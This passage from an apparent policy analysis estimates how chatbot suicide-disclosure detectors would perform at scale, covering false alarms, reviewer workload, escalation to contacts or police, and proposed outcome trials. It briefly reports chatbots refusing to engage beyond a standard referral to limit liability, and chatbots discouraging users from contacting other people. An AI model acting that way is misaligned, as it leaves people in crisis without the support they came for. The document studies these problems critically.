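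Disclosures are also more common than deaths. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users make one in a given week, about fifty times the share of VA patients who died by suicide in a month. But 0.15% is lower than the 0.6% of mental health visits that precede an attempt, so the base rate explains only part of the difference. The likelihood ratio, which explains more, is about 10 for the prediction models and would be 900 for a detector with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity.

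It is uncertain whether any detector is that good. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested the detector of a mental health chatbot called Sona on conversations that clinicians had labelled. It flagged all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and only 2 of 309 without, a specificity of 99.4%. The 309 included no ambiguous conversations, which made the test easier. Even so, at a base rate of 0.15%, that specificity would give a PPV of only 19%, with a range of 6% to 43% based on the confidence interval for specificity. To show that specificity is at least 99.9%, testers would need about 3,000 conversations without a disclosure and no false alarms.

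*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of 20,000 conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash, provides a little evidence on missed cases in real use. Clinicians read a random sample of 600 conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. Ash had offered crisis resources in all six. The study puts the upper limit for missed cases at 0.5% of all conversations. But with only six cases in the sample, Ash could be missing as many as 39% of such cases.

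Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026), in *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, found almost no research on live detection in general chatbots. A sensitivity of 90% is plausible for explicit disclosures, but it is probably too high an estimate for hints and scattered warning signs, which chatbots often miss in simulations.

If a company went further and scored its users' future risk, it would have the hospitals' problem on a larger scale. Among a billion users, the general-population suicide rate that Spittal and colleagues assumed, 1 in 10,000 a year, would mean about 1,900 deaths a week. A model that predicted those deaths with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity would flag about 50 million people, about 960 of whom, or one in 52,000, would die by suicide that week.

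The two tasks are starting to merge. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that danger in chatbot use often builds over days or weeks, and OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to catch such patterns. But the more a detector is used to predict a user's later risk, the more its developers need to know what happened to that user afterward, which a chatbot company seldom finds out.

### Reviewing the flags

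Suppose a chatbot has 1 billion weekly users and 0.15% of them, or 1.5 million, disclose suicidal planning or intent. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1.35 million of these people and misses 150,000. With 99.9% specificity, it also wrongly flags about 1 million of the other 998.5 million users. That makes roughly 2.35 million flags a week, about 57% of them correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take about 4,900 full-time staff.

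The company could instead review only users who have enrolled in alerts, or change the threshold:

| Detector | Flags a week | PPV | Disclosures missed | Reviewers for all users | Reviewers if 2% are enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sensitivity, 99% specificity | 11.3 million | 12% | 150,000 | 23,600 | 470 |
| 90% sensitivity, 99.9% specificity | 2.35 million | 57% | 150,000 | 4,900 | 98 |
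| 60% sensitivity, 99.99% specificity | 1.0 million | 90% | 600,000 | 2,100 | 42 |
| No errors | 1.5 million | 100% | 0 | 3,100 | 63 |

At the VA, a perfect model would produce a list of 179 names a month, which staff could easily handle. A perfect detector in a chatbot would still need 3,100 reviewers, because so many people disclose. Raising the threshold more than halves the work but quadruples the number of missed disclosures. Enrolment limits cut the work by 98% but leave everyone who isn't enrolled without a human reviewer.

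These figures are per user, and a user may have many conversations. If users average ten conversations a week, a weekly specificity of 99.9% per user requires about 99.99% per conversation.

Ash's developers have tried changing the threshold. An automated judge assessed each flagged conversation four times. When one vote was enough to send a conversation to clinicians, the clinicians confirmed 45 of the 276 they reviewed (16%). In a later batch with a stricter rule, they confirmed 35 of 68 (51%).

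A company could also send reviewers only the cases of imminent danger. If these make up as small a share of disclosures as they do at Crisis Text Line, the queue would be much shorter. But models have had the most trouble distinguishing between levels of risk.

### Matching the evidence to the response

A false alarm does the user very little harm if it only makes the chatbot's reply gentler, but a call to the user's family reveals something private, and perhaps untrue, to people they have to live with. A company should therefore have more evidence before it automates any part of a stronger response.

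| Response | Main cost of a false alarm | Evidence to require first |
|---|---|---|
| Gentler reply or a question about safety | An overcautious answer | Tests of replies in both risky and ordinary conversations |
| Helpline number | Irritation, or a feeling of dismissal | The above, and how many people use the number |
| Message to a chosen contact | Lost privacy and strained relationships | PPV of the alerts, results by group, and follow-up with users and contacts |
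| Police visit | Fear, force or unwanted hospital care | The share of visits that find imminent danger, what happened afterwards, and outside oversight |

This applies the idea of net benefit, with a higher minimum risk for each more drastic action. Suppose 10% of people who disclose planning or intent are in imminent danger. At a PPV of 57%, about 6% of flagged users would then be in imminent danger, which is more than enough to justify asking them about their safety. If a police visit is justified only when at least 10% of the people visited are in imminent danger, human reviewers would first have to screen out enough flagged users to raise the share from 6% to 10%.

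Sona's staff followed up on alerts before involving the police. In the second phase of Glasner and colleagues' study, 172 of 650 users set off 284 alerts, mostly through their answers to a depression questionnaire. Staff completed 71 assessments. They found neither recent suicidal thoughts nor a past attempt in 30, one or the other but no current suicidal thoughts in 40, and current suicidal thoughts in one. Only that last assessment led to a wellness check, and the person told police they had no suicidal intent. If every alert had gone straight to the police, there could have been 284 visits. But staff reached only 42% of the people who set off alerts, so nobody knows how many of the others needed urgent help.

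A mild safety measure can have little downside. OpenAI compared replies with and without safety summaries in everyday chats and found no meaningful difference in users' preferences. But the downside of a mild response is small only if the conversation continues. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) treats a chatbot's sudden withdrawal as a possible hazard in itself. The model tested nearly always expressed empathy and suggested seeking help, but it seldom invited the person to keep talking.

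Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support*, argue that some companies design chatbots to avoid liability by refusing to engage beyond a standard referral. A teenager who gets such a reply to a first disclosure may not try again. Kaveladze and colleagues want chatbots to act more like trained teachers or religious leaders, who ask directly about risk, stay with the person and work out a feasible next step together. They also suggest legal protection for developers who follow agreed guidelines. Several of them work for Microsoft, which would benefit from that protection, but their argument about replies has some independent support. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, found that giving eight language models a response protocol developed by clinicians reduced both risky replies and refusals.

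### Whether detection deters disclosure

Many people confide in a chatbot because no other person is involved, and alerting someone could remove that reason. One young person interviewed for *Navigating self-injury in a digital world* found AI easier to open up to "because you know it's not human". For *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention*, Greaves and Colucci (2025) interviewed 13 volunteers and staff at Shout, a UK crisis text service. One interviewee said texters commonly fear that the service will call the police, an ambulance or their school.

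Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 US adults with recent mental health problems who had used AI for emotional support. About 62% had turned to it partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One participant feared that nobody would look after her sick husband if she were admitted to hospital.

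Participants also ranked six possible replies to a disclosure of suicidal thoughts. Three offered crisis resources or a human, and three continued the conversation. The researchers scored the rankings so that positive numbers mean a preference for resources or a human. The score was 1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk.

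So the preference for a handover disappears in the group that may need it most, which was neutral on average. Participants as a whole were split on connecting the user to a human immediately, with 22% ranking it first and 25% ranking it last. They also rated crisis detection as important. *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* reports that almost all the patients in its interviews expected a human to step in if someone mentioned self-harm.

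These are preferences, and no study appears to have measured whether people disclose less when they know somebody may be told. In the Sona study, which comes closest, the app warned users that staff might contact them, and conversations still set off 50 alerts. But some users who remembered the warning were surprised when a person got in touch, so the study provides little evidence about what people disclose when they believe the warning.

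A rough calculation shows how much deterrence would be too much. Suppose a disclosure brings a benefit b from the chatbot's reply and an average further benefit a from alerts, and people who are deterred lose both. Alerts then do more good than harm only if:

share of people deterred < a / (a + b)

If everyone is enrolled and an alert adds half as much benefit as the reply, alerts are worthwhile unless they deter more than a third of people. If only 2% are enrolled, the average benefit of alerts is 50 times smaller, and they are worthwhile only if they deter less than about 1% of people. A company with few enrolled users therefore has a strong reason to tell unenrolled users that it will not alert anybody about them, provided that is true.

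### Languages, dialects and unsafe homes

The racial gaps in the health plans' models probably came largely from missing records and small numbers of recorded suicides. Neither should matter much to a detector that reads what someone is writing now. Its performance is more likely to vary by language and dialect, as with crisis lines' models. It may also miss people who switch between languages or joke about their distress.

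Zuromski and colleagues note that nearly all evaluations have been in English. They also cite a finding that Black youth in the US are five times as likely as White youth to use chatbots for mental health support. If a detector handled African American English badly, it would work poorly for many of the young people most likely to use chatbots for this support.

Chatbot companies have enough cases to test their detectors. About 140 known disclosures are enough to measure a sensitivity of around 90% to within five percentage points, and a language with a million weekly users would produce 1,500 disclosures a week at the average rate. Finding the disclosures that the detector missed is harder. In the main example above, only about one unflagged user in 6,700 has disclosed, so reading random conversations would be far too slow. Testers could sample more heavily from conversations that scored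 just below the threshold. They could also ask native speakers to rewrite the same disclosure in several dialects and compare the detector's scores.

Even if chatbots detected risk equally well, their responses would not necessarily be as safe. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, collected written accounts from 53 US adults who had used AI in a mental health crisis. One participant had not come out as LGBTQ+ and could not turn to family or friends because the people around them were homophobic. For a teenager in that position, alerting a parent could increase the danger. Zuromski and colleagues want researchers to study whether chatbots can recognise such cases.

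### What reviewers should record

The finding that Vanderbilt's clinicians often overlooked passive flags carries over poorly to chatbot companies, whose reviewers are paid to open every flag. At a PPV of 57% and five minutes per flag, a reviewer would also read about seven real disclosures an hour, rather than going months without one, so rushing and emotional exhaustion are more likely problems.

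The company should log the reason for each override, the detector's version and score, the language, and how much of the conversation the reviewer saw, along with the timing and workload data suggested for hospital alerts. The override rate means little by itself, since reviewers may be right to reject many conversations under one rule and fewer under another. Ash's clinicians, for example, rejected 84% under the loose rule and 49% under the strict one, and may have been correct in both cases.

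Sona's clinicians had to document each attempt to reach a user, and the software kept prompting them until they did. All 365 alerts in the study's two phases had a documented outcome. These records show where people drop out of the process, but, like VA's near-perfect compliance figures, they can't show whether staff judged the cases well. To test that, a company could send a random 5% of rejected flags to a second reviewer who doesn't know about the first decision. Some disagreement is inevitable, as it was among the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI, but the rate would show how much an alert depends on who is on duty.

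### The chatbot also replies

Earlier triage tools only pass information to somebody else. If VA's model misses a patient, that patient still gets ordinary care. A chatbot answers the user whether or not its detector catches a disclosure, and its answer can help or harm. The chatbot can therefore both cause harm and fail to prevent it. This double risk is new for triage software, but crisis counsellors also carry it, since they listen, judge the danger and reply, and can do all three badly. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, goes too far in claiming that the risk has no parallel in human clinical practice.

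In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 75% of participants found their conversations with AI helpful often or very often, and 3% found them harmful that often. Yet 54% had experienced at least one behaviour that the researchers considered likely to facilitate harm, such as discouraging contact with other people. The share was 67% among those with active suicidal thoughts in the past year and 44% among the rest, although the two groups reported similar benefits. Chatbots may behave worse with people in crisis, or those people may have more conversations in which such behaviour is possible, and a survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

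The reply also matters more than the alert because it reaches everyone. In the previous section's example with 2% enrolment, alerts went out for 1.3% of adults in danger. Better replies would therefore do as much good overall if they helped each person about 1/77 as much as an alert does on average.

Zuromski and colleagues fear that teenagers who feel understood by a chatbot will put off seeking help from people. Ajmani and colleagues' accounts suggest otherwise, since 60% of respondents took a constructive step after using the AI, such as using a coping technique, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. But most of those respondents were satisfied with the AI, and the study had no comparison group, so the question is open.

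### Studies of outcomes

The VA found no effect on deaths, but that result doesn't predict what chatbot alerts would do, because the people, the timing and the response are all different. The need to measure outcomes separately from accuracy does carry over. In their systematic review, *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm*, Kelly, Franz and colleagues (2026) call for studies that follow people in real life after a chatbot has replied.

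The easiest trial would randomise the wording of helpline messages. None of Ajmani and colleagues' 53 respondents reported contacting a helpline after talking to an AI, even when it kept suggesting one. This is weak evidence against such messages, because only four respondents had turned to the AI with active suicidal thoughts. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbot suggested professional or crisis support were no more likely to contact a professional. Those whose chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. But people with supportive friends may be more likely both to get that suggestion and to follow it, which is why a trial should assign the wording at random.

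If 2% of people who see the usual message contact a helpline, about 21,000 people in each group would normally be enough to detect a rise to 2.4%. At the rates assumed above, a chatbot with a billion users would detect that many disclosures in just over five hours. The helpline could give each version of the message its own number or link and count contacts without recording names.

Zuromski and colleagues, who work at Crisis Text Line, also propose testing "warm handoffs", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a counsellor. Crisis lines might not have the capacity for this. If 2% of 1.5 million people accepted a handoff each week, crisis lines would get 30,000 extra conversations a week. Crisis Text Line handled about 12,000 a week in 2017–18. The extra conversations would be spread over many countries, but a trial should still measure how much longer other people wait.

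To test alerts, a company could randomly invite some users to name a contact, then compare hospital treatment for self-harm between everyone invited and everyone not invited. Comparing the full groups would prevent differences between people who choose to enrol and people who don't from distorting the result. If the invitation raised enrolment from 2% to 12%, it would change the enrolment of only one person in ten, so the trial would need about 100 times as many people as one in which everybody followed their assignment. Introducing alerts in different regions in random order and comparing treatment rates before and after would work less well, because with 2% enrolment the regional rates would hardly change.

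A hospital trial could be much smaller. When chatbot users leave hospital after self-harm, staff could help half of them set up a contact as part of their safety plan, then use health records to count repeat self-harm in both groups. If 16% would otherwise harm themselves again within a year, about 5,000 patients in each group would usually be enough to detect a fall to 14%.

Linking chatbot accounts to health records would answer more questions, such as how often people the chatbot didn't flag later attempt suicide. It would also combine two of a person's most sensitive records. Researchers would need explicit consent, and people who give it may differ from other users or may write differently once they know someone could read their chats. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) finds that users' trust depends closely on how companies handle their data, and argues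 for legally enforceable oversight. An independent body could link the records and give the company only totals.

Zuromski and colleagues describe a smaller alternative, in which researchers would send high-risk teenagers short surveys several times a day and match the answers to their chatbot transcripts. Participants could use a research version of the chatbot, which is less natural, or download their own transcripts, which takes effort and lets them leave things out.

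Researchers could not ethically withhold a helpline number from someone in danger, but they could compare two reasonable messages. Before the study begins, they would also have to decide what to do when they find a disclosure in a transcript that is several hours old.
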